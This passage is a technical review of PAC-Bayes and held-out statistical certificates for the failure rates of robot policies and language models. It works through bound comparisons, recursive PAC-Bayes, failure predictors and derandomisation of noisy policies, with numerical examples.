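With 40% of the points set aside for the prior, Catoni's form and the trained Δ gave lower average bounds than the Chernoff bound did at any split. The ordinary kl form was the loosest PAC-Bayes bound. The exact binomial calculation gave the lowest bounds overall, using 40% of the points for training and 60% for testing.

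At n = 30, this split leaves 18 test points. If the classifier gets one wrong, the exact limit at 90% confidence is about 20% and the Chernoff limit about 24%. With so few points, this difference is enough to determine which method has the better certificate.

However, the test-set method, which had the best certificates, produced worse classifiers. At the 40% split, its true error rate was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes method, because its classifier had learned from only 12 points while the PAC-Bayes posterior had used all 30. A developer who chose the method with the lowest provable failure rate would therefore give users a classifier that makes more mistakes.

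The experiment was limited to one-dimensional tasks with Gaussian priors and posteriors. Choosing the best split after seeing the results would also strictly require a union bound. Foong and colleagues also note that Langford had found test-set bounds tighter than PAC-Bayes on data sets of about 145 examples.

### When the episodes must also train the policy

Suppose a developer has only 30 episodes and no simulator. They could train on 15 and hold out 15. If the policy succeeds in all 15 held-out episodes, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 18.1%. A PAC-Bayes certificate from all 30 episodes, also without failures, is lower only if the KL divergence is below 0.6. This requires the posterior's centre to stay within 1.1 noise standard deviations of the prior's, which leaves little room for learning.

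PAC-Bayes does better than a held-out test if halving the training data badly damages the policy. Suppose a policy trained on 15 of 30 episodes fails in 3 of the 15 held-out ones, so the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 44%. If training on all 30 episodes gives a noisy policy that never fails on them, its PAC-Bayes limit is below 44% for any KL divergence up to 12.

PAC-Bayes therefore helps only when a small change to the weights improves the policy a lot and the developer needs most of the episodes to find that change. A policy that has already learned a similar task might meet these conditions. Steier similarly concludes from research on bandit problems, where each episode is a single decision, that PAC-Bayes is most useful when there are many possible policies but the good ones lie close together. Steier's comparison is with older bounds that cover every possible policy equally,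 not with a held-out test, which is harder to beat.

A developer could also certify a policy on held-out episodes, then retrain on all 30 and deploy the result. The retrained policy would probably be better, but the certificate would apply only to the earlier one. Retraining can make a policy worse, and no unused episodes would be left to detect this.

### Using part of the data to choose the prior

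The most common way to reduce the KL divergence is to split the data. The developer trains a prior on the first part and computes the bound on the second, while the posterior can use both. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ambroladze and colleagues proposed this method in 2007 and found that it did not always help.

Using some of the audit episodes to choose the prior leaves fewer for computing the bound. Suppose a developer has 30 episodes, the noisy policy never fails on them, and its KL divergence from a prior chosen without data is 10. The kl form of the bound then gives an upper limit of 40% on the policy's failure rate. If 15 episodes are enough to find a prior that reduces the divergence to 1, the other 15 give a limit of 33%, so the split helps. If the original divergence were only 5, the limit without a split would be 29%, and the same split would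 make it worse.

The held-out audit is the extreme case of this method, in which the developer stops changing the policy after the first part of the data, so the posterior equals the prior and the KL divergence is zero. The exact limit from 15 clean episodes is then 18%, compared with 33% in the example. Continuing to train on the second part is worthwhile only if it improves the policy enough to make up for the weaker bound.

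### Bounding the change from a reference policy

After setting aside the first part of the data, the developer can also use it to train a reference policy h. The noisy policy's failure rate is then

R(Q) = [R(Q) − R(h)] + R(h).

The difference in brackets is called the excess loss. Mhammedi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to bound it with PAC-Bayes and to bound R(h) with an ordinary held-out limit, which has no KL term. Both calculations use the second part of the data.

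This works well when the two policies usually succeed and fail in the same episodes. In each episode, the difference between their scores is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 when both have the same outcome. If the outcomes rarely differ, the average difference varies little between samples, so fewer episodes are enough to estimate it.

The ordinary kl form can't take advantage of this low variance. A method called split-kl writes the difference Z as

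Z = −1 + [1 if Z ≥ 0] + [1 if Z ≥ 1],

where each bracket is 0 if its condition is false. Each bracket has only two possible values, so the developer can bound its average with the binary kl and add the results.

Suppose 1,000 episodes remain after training the reference, which fails in 100 of them. The noisy policy fails in 9% of them on average and never fails where the reference succeeds. The KL divergence is 10. Applying the kl form directly to the noisy policy limits its failure rate to 15.2% at 95% confidence. If the developer instead bounds the excess loss and the reference's failure rate separately, dividing the error probability equally between the two bounds, the limits are 1.8 percentage points and 12.0%, for a total of 13.8%.

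This is a clear improvement, but the exact limit for the reference policy alone is 11.7%, so the developer would get a stronger certificate by deploying the reference, even though the noisy policy failed less often in the same episodes.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Both methods waste information, because the episodes that train the prior do not count towards the final bound. A prior trained on ten episodes and one trained on ten thousand get the same treatment. Wu and colleagues solve this problem by bounding the prior's own failure rate as well. They write

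R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that must not depend on the later part of the data. They use γ = ½ in their experiments. With two parts, the method works as follows.

1. Choose a prior P0 without looking at the data, and train a second distribution P on the first part.
2. Bound R(P) with all the data, treating P as a posterior and P0 as its prior.
3. Train the final posterior Q, with P as its prior.
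4. Bound R(Q) − ½R(P) with the second part, using an extended version of split-kl.
5. Add half the limit from step 2.

Step 2 is valid because a posterior may depend on any part of the data. The developer can split the data into more parts and repeat the process, using each posterior as the next prior.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each has ten classes and 60,000 training images. The split methods used half the images for the prior. The table gives average test errors and certified limits for the noisy networks.

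| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST limit | Fashion test error | Fashion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chosen without data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 parts | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

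The recursive method must split the data into several parts before its bounds beat those of the excess-loss method. With eight parts, the first has only 469 images. On MNIST, the distribution over networks from that stage has a test error of 53% and an upper bound of 61%. By the last stage, successive distributions are so similar that the KL divergence between them is only 0.06% of the number of images used to compute the bound.

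The recursive PAC-Bayes method improves greatly on earlier ones, but a held-out test still gives a stronger certificate. For a noisy network that misclassifies 9.7% of MNIST's 10,000 test images, the exact upper limit on the error rate from the test is about 10.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 15.8% from the recursive method.

The recursive method is also unsuitable for very small samples. If the sample is split into T parts, each bound gets an error probability of δ/T, and the extended split-kl method divides this share by three. Suppose a developer splits 30 episodes into two halves and sees no failures and zero KL divergence at every stage. The recursive bound on the failure rate is 46%, while the ordinary kl bound is 16.4%. Tasdighi and colleagues have since adapted the recursion to evaluation runs of trained locomotion policies.

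### How many prompts a language-model certificate needs

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives certificates for language models using the prompts they were trained on. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so its score on a prompt varies between attempts. The proof treats these random choices as numbers drawn in advance, independently of the model, so each model's answer is a fixed function of the prompt and those numbers. The randomness is then the same for every candidate model, like the random disturbances in a robot's environment.

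Suppose the developer needs C bits to describe what the model learned, has m prompts and samples g answers to each. The model's true accuracy is then at least its observed accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√g) √([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m)).

The term C ln 2 has the role of the KL divergence, because the prior gives less weight to models that take longer to describe. If g is large, the developer can keep the penalty below ε by using about

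m = [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

prompts. For a 6,000-bit description at 95% confidence, a penalty of 10 percentage points takes about 209,000 prompts and one of 5 points takes about 836,000. With only 30 prompts, a penalty below 50 points requires a description of at most nine bits.

The experiments used between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts to certify a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. A standard LoRA adapter is too large for these bounds, so the experiments used one only as a teacher for a much smaller adapter, whose numbers were each rounded to one of five values.

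The small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. Their certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below their observed accuracy but exceeded the original model's accuracy on every task. On three of the four tasks, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7 to 8 points, and compressing the teacher into the small adapter lost another 6 to 11 points.

A held-out test would take less work and give a tighter bound. The paper notes that the compression penalty disappears when the developer chooses the model independently of the test data. With 4,096 fresh prompts, less than 1% of even the smallest data set, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most about 1.9 points below the observed accuracy. The developer could also certify the more accurate teacher without compressing it. The compression bounds help explain why training on these prompts generalises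 to new ones, but the developer doesn't need them to certify the model.

Held-out certificates can also need more data than a developer has, especially when the policy only just meets the standard. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deciding which training updates a language model should accept when the program that checks its answers is unreliable. The target is for at most 8% of accepted updates to push the model in the wrong direction. This limits errors during training but does not certify the finished model's failure rate.

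Their system averages a score over all proposed updates, including rejected ones. An accepted update scores 0.92 if it is harmful and −0.08 if it is not, and a rejected one scores 0. To certify the 8% limit, the average must be below zero by at least

√(ln(3G/δ) / (2n)),

where G is the number of acceptance rules under comparison and n is the number of held-out records. With the 512 records that Hu and colleagues list, this margin is at least 0.063 at 95% confidence. The main version of their system accepts 41% of updates, so its average score would be only −0.033 even if it never accepted a harmful one. It therefore couldn't earn a certificate from 512 records, although they report that the certificate was satisfied in 57 of 60 runs. In their main experiment, 6.97% of accepted updates were harmful. Certifying the 8% limit at that rate would take about 113,000 records, even with only one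 rule under consideration.

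## What certificates for learned controllers have achieved

PAC-Bayes certificates for simulated robots have guaranteed failure rates no higher than about 5% to 30%. They work best when the developer chooses from a short list of policies or starts from a prior that already performs well. More recent research on reinforcement learning has bounded other quantities, such as a policy's expected reward, which are less informative about how often the policy fails.

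### Choosing among fifty steering rules

Majumdar and colleagues simulated a ground robot that drives at 2.5 metres per second through a walled area with 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. Its sensor measures distances along 20 rays. The robot steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so it turns away from whatever is closest. Two numbers determine all the weights, and each of the 50 candidate policies uses a different pair. An episode lasts five seconds and fails if the robot hits an obstacle.

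The researchers trained the posterior on between 100 and 10,000 environments. The table compares their certificates, at 99% confidence, with the exact binomial limit that a held-out audit would give if it used the same number of fresh environments and found collisions at the measured rate.

| Environments | PAC-Bayes limit | Measured collision rate | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% | 17.9% |
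| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% |

The PAC-Bayes bounds are within two percentage points of the held-out bounds, and they need no environments beyond those used for training. They can be this tight because the KL divergence from a uniform prior over 50 policies is at most about 3.9.

The first row also shows that training results can understate the failure rate. The kl form of the bound implies that the noisy policy collided in fewer than 5% of the 100 training environments, but its true collision rate was 8.7%, a difference the certificate allowed for.

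However, an exact binomial bound would have made better use of those 100 environments than PAC-Bayes did. If the policies in the posterior collided in less than 5% of the environments on average, at least one of them collided in four or fewer. The binomial upper limit on that policy's collision rate, with a union bound over the 50 candidates, is at most 15.8%. This is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 17.8%, and it applies to a single fixed policy.

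### Gaussian noise on ten weights

Majumdar and colleagues next constrain the steering weights only to be left-right symmetric, which leaves ten weights to train. The prior adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a hand-designed steering rule, which range from about 6 to 10 in magnitude.

The certificate computed from 100 environments guarantees with 99% confidence that the noisy policy collides at most 22.4% of the time. Its measured collision rate was about 7.5%, slightly better than that of the policy from the list of 50, but its certificate was weaker.

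Training can't have changed the hand-designed rule much, so most of the policy's skill must have come from the person who designed the prior. Even if the noisy policy never collided in training, the KL divergence must be below 18 to give a limit of 22.4%. With this prior, that means the ten weights moved a total distance of at most about 0.6.

### Grasping unfamiliar objects

In the grasping experiment, a simulated robot arm views an object through a depth camera, and a neural network chooses where to grasp it and at what angle. An episode succeeds if the arm lifts the object more than two centimetres. Most of the network is an image classifier with fixed weights, which other researchers had trained on photographs. Only the last three layers have noise. The prior keeps their weights near zero because this makes the arm grasp the object close to its centre of mass, which is a sensible default.

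Majumdar and colleagues used 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, to certify with 99% confidence that a learned policy would succeed at least 70.6% of the time. The policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 unseen objects. An exact binomial lower bound computed from those 1,000 tests would guarantee a success rate of about 79% at the same confidence.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers estimated the failure rate on the training objects from only 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. If that rate was also 18%, the correction for sampling error raises it to 23%, before the theorem's own margin is added. With 30,000 draws, as in the steering experiment, the certificate would guarantee a success rate of about 75%.

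The PAC-Bayes penalty may also have improved the policy. A network with the same architecture, trained without noise or a penalty, succeeded on about 78% of the test objects.

### Twenty real flights

Majumdar and colleagues also tested a policy on a real drone, the 75-gram Parrot Swing. They trained a posterior over 100 steering rules in 1,000 simulated environments and certified a success rate of at least 88.6% with 99% confidence. The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights.

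The drone failed in two of 20 flights, which are too few to confirm the certified limit of 11.4%. The exact 95% upper limit on the real failure rate from these flights is 28.3%. A drone that failed in a quarter of its flights would have about a 9% chance of failing two or fewer times in 20. If the drone kept failing in 10% of its flights, it would take about 1,400 flights to bring the exact limit down to 11.4%.

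The certificate covers only the simulated distribution, which includes the obstacle layouts and a simplified model of the drone's motion. The researchers fitted that model to measurements of the real drone, but the theorem doesn't account for any remaining error.

Even the real flights used simulated depth measurements. The Swing has no sensor for detecting obstacles, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore provide little evidence of how well the policy would perform with the errors of a real sensor.

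### Better priors

Majumdar's group then looked for better priors. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two attempts from 2020. One, for vision-based drone navigation, trained the prior on part of the data. The other trained it by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations, and certified a 93% success rate at grasping mugs.

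Agarwal and colleagues instead get the prior from a generative model, a program that produces synthetic environments. These environments can differ from those the robot will face.

1. Generate 50 synthetic data sets, each containing 50 environments.
2. Train one policy on each data set. Fix the random seed, so that the data set fully determines the policy.
3. Give the 50 policies equal prior probability, and use the real environments to choose the posterior.

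The resulting drone policies have about 14,000 weights each, but the KL divergence can't exceed 3.9, because the posterior is a distribution over only 50 trained networks. The generative model affects how good the candidates are. If it produces unhelpful environments, the certificate will be weak but still valid.

In the drone experiment, the "real" environments were also simulated. Each contained 23 obstacles, and the best generative model produced environments with 30. The table compares this model with the earlier method of splitting the data, at 99% confidence.

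| Environments | Limit, generative prior | Measured | Limit, split data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

The generative prior improved both the certificates and the policies. Agarwal and colleagues tried six obstacle counts, each giving a different prior, so reporting the best one strictly requires a union bound. The union bound would raise the 20.9% limit only to about 21.6%.

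A more serious problem is that these percentages are not failure rates. The drone makes up to 12 short movements, and its score is the share that a collision prevents it from completing. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 16.8% limit as a guarantee that the drone will navigate at least 83.2% of environments successfully. But a drone that always crashed after ten movements would never finish the course, yet its score of 16.7% would be within the limit.

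Their mug experiment does certify a failure rate, for a robot arm that had to grasp a mug and lift it ten centimetres. The synthetic objects were hollow cylinders, and the certifying data were 500 simulated mugs from ShapeNet. The certified success rate was 94.6%, slightly above the 93% from imitation learning with the same mugs. The paper gives δ as 0.99 here, presumably meaning 99% confidence.

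The real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 grasps without further training. It tried only ten mugs, three times each, so the grasps were not 30 independent draws from a distribution over mugs. Even if they had been, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 14.9%, nearly three times the certified 5.4%.

### Certifying a failure predictor

A developer can certify a failure predictor that monitors a policy, instead of certifying the policy itself. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train such a predictor for a fixed policy whose workings may be unknown. The predictor receives the robot's recent sensor readings and can raise an alarm at any step. It makes an error if it raises an alarm in an episode that would have succeeded, or if it fails to raise one before a failure.

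The PAC-Bayes bound limits how often the predictor makes either error. As in certificates for policies, each episode counts as one data point. The bound requires noise in the predictor's weights but not in the policy.

A failure predictor needs more than a low error rate to be useful. If the policy fails in 5% of episodes, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 5% of the time, but it misses every failure. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, and let the developer give missed failures more weight in training. They report that the bounds closely matched the observed error rates in tests on drone navigation and grasping.

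An alarm makes the robot safer only if the robot has a safe backup, such as hovering or asking for help. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of episodes and the predictor misses a fifth of those failures. The combined system then fails in 2% of episodes if the backup always works, and more often if it doesn't. The predictor's certificate does not cover the backup. To certify the combined system, an auditor could run the policy, predictor and backup together on fresh episodes and count the failures.

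### Certificates for predicted returns

Tasdighi and colleagues describe their certificates for reinforcement learning as tight enough for practical use. However, the certificates bound the error of a network that predicts a policy's reward and do not directly bound how often the policy fails.

In one study, researchers trained policies for five locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, then froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes. They used these episodes to train a second network, with noisy weights, to predict the policy's discounted return from the states it visits. The discounted return is a sum of rewards that gives less weight to later ones. The certificate is an upper limit on this network's average squared error, at 96.5% confidence. The researchers measured the test error on another 100 episodes.

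For each task, the table gives the average result for the five fully trained policies, scaled by the largest return observed on that task. One method uses half of the data to choose the prior, and the other uses the recursive bound with six stages.

| Task | Test error, single split | Limit, single split | Test error, recursive | Limit, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
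| Half-Cheetah | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Hopper | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.244 |
| Walker2d | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The bounds are about 1.3 to 2.8 times the test errors. Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that deeper recursion generally gives the tightest bounds, but the single split gave a tighter bound for 20 of these 25 policies. Bounds for policies from early in training were sometimes far looser. One Hopper policy had a recursive bound of 2.85 and a test error of 0.155.

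A low prediction error means that the policy's return is predictable, which can be true of a bad policy, such as one that makes a robot fall over at the start of every episode. The lowest test error in the study, 0.004, was for a Hopper policy from the earliest stage of training.

The proof also assumes that the data points are independent. Successive states in an episode are nearly identical, so Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth one, but the states they keep are still dependent. With their discount factor of 0.99, the returns from two states five steps apart share almost all of the same future rewards. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, keeping every fifth state gives 20,000 data points from 100 independent episodes. With zero KL divergence, the allowance in the kl form would be about 0.0005 for 20,000 points and 0.067 for 100, so counting states instead of episodes makes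 the certificate much tighter.

The same 100 episodes could support a direct certificate of the failure rate, without a second network. For example, if the robot never fell in them, the exact 95% upper limit on its rate of falling would be 3.0%.

### Dependence between successive steps

The theorem by Zitouni and colleagues directly accounts for dependence between steps. Their bound limits how far a noisy policy's expected discounted return can fall below the observed average. They first released the work in October 2025 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

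The proof first bounds how much one step can affect the average return. With T episodes, rewards between 0 and R_max, and a discount factor of γ, changing the reward at step h of one episode changes that average by at most γ^(h − 1) R_max / T. If all the steps were independent, these limits would bound the error in the average through McDiarmid's inequality. Daniel Paulin extended the inequality to Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before.

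Paulin's version includes a number τ based on the mixing time, which is how many steps the system takes to nearly forget where it started. Zitouni and colleagues combine it with the usual change of measure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected return is at least the observed average minus

R_max √(τ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)] (1 − γ^(2H)) / [T(1 − γ²)]),

where H is the number of steps per episode. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for an earlier PAC-Bayes bound. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 100 million.

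The PB-SAC algorithm adds this bound to an existing method, Soft Actor-Critic. Every 20,000 steps, it runs 100 fresh episodes of 500 steps, adjusts the posterior to improve the bound and calculates a new certificate. In plots for four MuJoCo tasks, the certified return rises during training and follows the observed return. On Half-Cheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps. PB-SAC performed about as well as Soft Actor-Critic.

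The bound's tightness depends heavily on τ. With 100 episodes, γ = 0.99, 90% confidence and zero KL divergence, the penalty is about 1.15 √τ times R_max, or about 12 R_max for τ = 100 and 36 R_max for τ = 1,000, compared with a largest possible return of about 99 R_max. A KL divergence of 10 would more than double both penalties.

Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. They guard against underestimating it, for example by using the largest of several estimates, but the stated confidence does not include the risk that the final estimate is too low.

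A much simpler way to handle the dependence is to count each episode as one data point. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a penalty of about 10.7 R_max under the same conditions, without any assumption about mixing. The new bound is tighter only if τ is below about 85, or below about 18 if the KL divergence is 10. PB-SAC could use the simpler bound, because it calculates the certificate from episodes that it did not use to adjust the posterior.

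The proof behind the certificates also underestimates how much one action can change an episode's weighted return. PB-SAC runs only the centre policy and reweights each episode by how much more or less likely the noisy policy was to take the same actions. Changing one action can therefore change the weight of the whole episode. If a different final action reduces the weight from 1 to nearly 0, almost all of the episode's return is lost, but the proof allows for only a tiny change at the last step.

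Zitouni and colleagues' assumption that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max does not make their proof valid. They show that capping large weights makes the certificate more conservative, but their experiments use a different formula that can give an episode more weight than its true ratio. The proof therefore does not establish 90% confidence for the certificates they report.

Even a valid bound on discounted return would be a poor substitute for a bound on the failure rate. With γ = 0.99, a reward lost at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same reward lost at step 1, so a policy could fall near the end of every long episode and lose almost no discounted return.

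*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* reviews methods that plan a robot's path so that its measurements are less correlated. This can help the robot learn more from one environment, but a certificate for new environments still requires a sample of independent environments.

### Where the certificates work

The experiments that certify collision and failed-grasp rates all restrict what the posterior can learn from the certifying data. The developer chooses from 50 or 100 policies, trains ten weights around a hand-designed rule, or adds noise to a few layers on top of a pretrained network. These experiments don't show that PAC-Bayes can certify a large policy that has noise on every weight and learns most of its skill from the certifying episodes.

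These certificates also depend on fast simulation. Each simulated run of the ground robot took about 0.01 seconds, so the three million runs used to certify the ten-weight policy would take about eight hours on one processor. The grasping certificate required two million combinations of weights and objects. A developer who can only test a physical robot could not certify a Gaussian posterior on this scale, but could still certify a short list of fixed policies. Testing 50 policies in 100 environments, for example, requires 5,000 runs.

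The lowest certified failure rate is 5.4%. For the ground robot, the bound with 10,000 environments is 9.6%, already close to the true collision rate of 8.3%, so a much lower bound would require a better policy, not just better statistics.

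## Whether the certificate covers the policy without noise

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average failure rate of policies drawn from the posterior. Most developers deploy one fixed policy, usually the one at the posterior's centre, with no noise added to its weights. The theorem does not cover that policy. Shrinking the posterior to a single point at the centre does not solve this, because its KL divergence from a continuous prior would then be infinite. Converting the guarantee into one for a fixed policy, called derandomisation, requires either further assumptions or a weaker bound.

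### A centre policy that always fails

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with a pillar in the middle, and a single weight w determines how it steers. The robot passes on the left if w is below −0.001 and on the right if w is above 0.001. In between, it turns too little and hits the pillar. The prior and the posterior over w are both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

About 0.08% of draws fall between −0.001 and 0.001, so the noisy policy fails in 0.08% of episodes. With 1,000 episodes and a KL divergence of zero, the kl form gives an upper limit of 1.0% at 95% confidence. This certificate is correct for the noisy policy, but the centre policy has w = 0 and hits the pillar in every episode.

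Training on the bound would not necessarily fix the problem. Moving the centre to one side makes the noisy policy fail slightly less often, but it also increases the KL divergence. For Catoni's form with β = 1 and 1,000 episodes, the larger KL divergence raises the bound more than the lower failure rate reduces it at every distance, so the best centre for this noise scale is still w = 0.

In practice, policies usually do better without the noise. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, noise roughly doubled the test error. But they learned this by testing the noiseless network on fresh images, and such a test already gives a held-out bound on that network's error rate.

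### What the average implies about one draw

Failure rates are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing a policy with a failure rate of at least *a* is at most R(Q)/*a*. If R(Q) is at most 1%, then at most 10% of drawn policies fail in a tenth or more of episodes, and at most 2% fail in half or more.

The inequality limits the total probability that the posterior gives to bad policies. But a Gaussian posterior gives zero probability to the policy at its centre, the one without noise, so that policy could have any failure rate without changing the average over the posterior.

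In a large network, almost no draws are close to the centre. The typical distance is σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With a million weights and σ = 0.01, nearly every draw is about 10 from the centre, and essentially none are closer than 5. The average is therefore almost entirely over policies in a thin shell around the centre.

### Deploying the noisy policy

The simplest solution is to deploy the noisy policy itself. The developer then has to decide how often to redraw the weights. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that in classical PAC-Bayes, the system draws a new predictor for each input, which for a policy means new weights for each episode.

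Redrawing at every step would create a different policy, which the certificate does not cover. In the corridor, the robot would keep switching between left and right and could drive straight into the pillar.

If each robot in a fleet permanently keeps one policy drawn from the posterior, the certificate bounds only the expected failure rate across the fleet. For a single robot, Markov's inequality gives a much weaker guarantee.

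Noise causes practical problems besides making the policy worse. Herceg notes that control engineers usually deploy deterministic controllers because they need repeatable tests. For language models, Lamb and colleagues point out that repeated sampling would slow the system down.

### Bounds for a single drawn policy

A developer who wants fixed weights can draw once from the posterior, keep the result and certify that draw. The bounds for this are called disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, use two of them. The first, based on work by Rivasplata and colleagues, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of w:

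kl(r(w), R(w)) ≤ [ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Q(w) and P(w) are the probability densities of w under the posterior and the prior. To prove the bound, we multiply e^(n kl(r(w), R(w))) by P(w)/Q(w) and average over draws of w from the posterior. The posterior density cancels, leaving an average of e^(n kl(r(w), R(w))) over the prior. The mean of this average over samples is at most 2√n, as in the proof of the ordinary theorem, and the bound then follows from Markov's inequality.

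The penalty varies from draw to draw. When the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same noise scale, its average is the KL divergence and its standard deviation is √(2KL). In the worked example on choosing the noise scale, the KL divergence was 69 and the certified limit was 22.3%. If a draw fails as often in the sample as the average draw but its penalty is one standard deviation above average, its limit would be 23.7%.

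Certification takes far fewer runs with these bounds, because the developer only has to measure one policy's failure rate. With 100 environments, this takes 100 runs after training, compared with three million in Majumdar and colleagues' work.

The same formula gives no guarantee for the centre policy, because the developer chose that policy instead of drawing it at random. The calculation still produces a plausible limit, since ln(Q/P) at the centre equals the KL divergence when the noise scales are equal. A developer who draws ten policies and keeps the best is also choosing, and must divide δ by ten to account for it.

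The second bound, from Viallard and colleagues, replaces the density ratio with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It depends on a number λ > 1, which the developer fixes in advance:

kl(r(w), R(w)) ≤ [D_λ(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n)] / n.

For Gaussians with equal noise, D_λ is λ times the KL divergence. The penalty is the same for every draw, so it is easier to minimise during training, but the bound is looser. In the worked example, λ = 1.25 gives a limit of about 26%.

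With either bound, the deployed policy still has noise in its weights, although that noise is now fixed. The deployed policy will usually perform worse than the centre policy.

### An exact correction for quadratic costs

Herceg certifies the centre policy directly, but only for linear systems with known dynamics, where the cost of an episode is a weighted sum of squared states and control inputs. Herceg describes each controller by how the system responds to disturbances under that controller, which makes the cost a quadratic function of the controller's parameters.

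A quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so we can calculate exactly how noise changes its average. Let L be the true expected cost, L̂ the observed average cost, and m the centre. Noise with covariance matrix Σ raises the true cost by tr(GΣ) and the observed cost by tr(ĜΣ), where the matrices G and Ĝ contain the coefficients of the squared terms. Substituting both into the PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy controller gives

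L(m) ≤ L̂(m) + C + tr((Ĝ − G)Σ),

where C is the complexity penalty, which includes the KL divergence. The effects of noise on the true and observed costs nearly cancel, and only their difference remains. The true G is unknown, but when the disturbances are Gaussian with mean zero, Herceg limits this difference by using how far their measured covariance can be from the true one.

Herceg tested the method on a simulated double integrator, which behaves like a mass pushed along a line. Each episode lasted ten steps, and the controller had 110 free parameters. The table gives the average cost on new disturbances for controllers trained in three ways. Ridge regularisation is a standard method that penalises large parameters.

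| Training episodes | No regularisation | Ridge regularisation | Centre of the PAC-Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164.0 | 4.96 | 3.22 |
| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

Training on the bound clearly produced better controllers when data were scarce. However, the results are costs, and a low average cost is only indirect evidence of a low failure rate. If failure means a cost above some threshold, Markov's inequality shows that the failure rate is at most the average cost divided by that threshold. For example, a certified average cost of 4 and a threshold of 40 give a limit of 10%. Certifying a 1% failure rate this way would require a threshold 100 times the average cost.

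The correction doesn't work for a score that can only be 0 or 1, because that score is flat except where it jumps. For the corridor robot, the failure rate is 100% at w = 0 and at all nearby weights, so its curvature there is zero. A correction based on this curvature would also be zero, but the failure rates of the centre policy and the noisy policy differ by 99.92 percentage points.

### Smooth losses and margins

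*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) generalises this approach to neural networks. It begins with losses that are convex in the weights, for which derandomisation is easy because the centre's loss is never higher than the average loss around it. A bound on the noisy policy's loss therefore also covers the centre. Without convexity this can fail, as in the corridor robot example, where the midpoint between two good policies can be a bad one.

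For losses that aren't convex, they write the bound for the centre as

L(m) ≤ L̂(m) + C + Ω,

Ω = [L(m) − L(Q)] − [L̂(m) − L̂(Q)],

where L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the noisy policy's true and observed losses. Ω measures how much the gap between the centre and the noisy policy differs between the true distribution and the sample. Herceg's correction is the value of Ω for a quadratic cost.

This formula handles the corridor robot correctly. Every episode is the same, so the true and observed losses are equal and Ω is zero. But the formula also includes the centre's observed failure rate, which is 100%, so the limit is not misleadingly low.

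The difficulty is finding an upper limit on Ω from data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do this for cases where the loss varies smoothly with the network's output and the output varies smoothly with the network's weights. Their limit on Ω grows with the slopes and curvatures, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general theorem also contains a constant with no stated value, which a developer would need to find before calculating a certificate.

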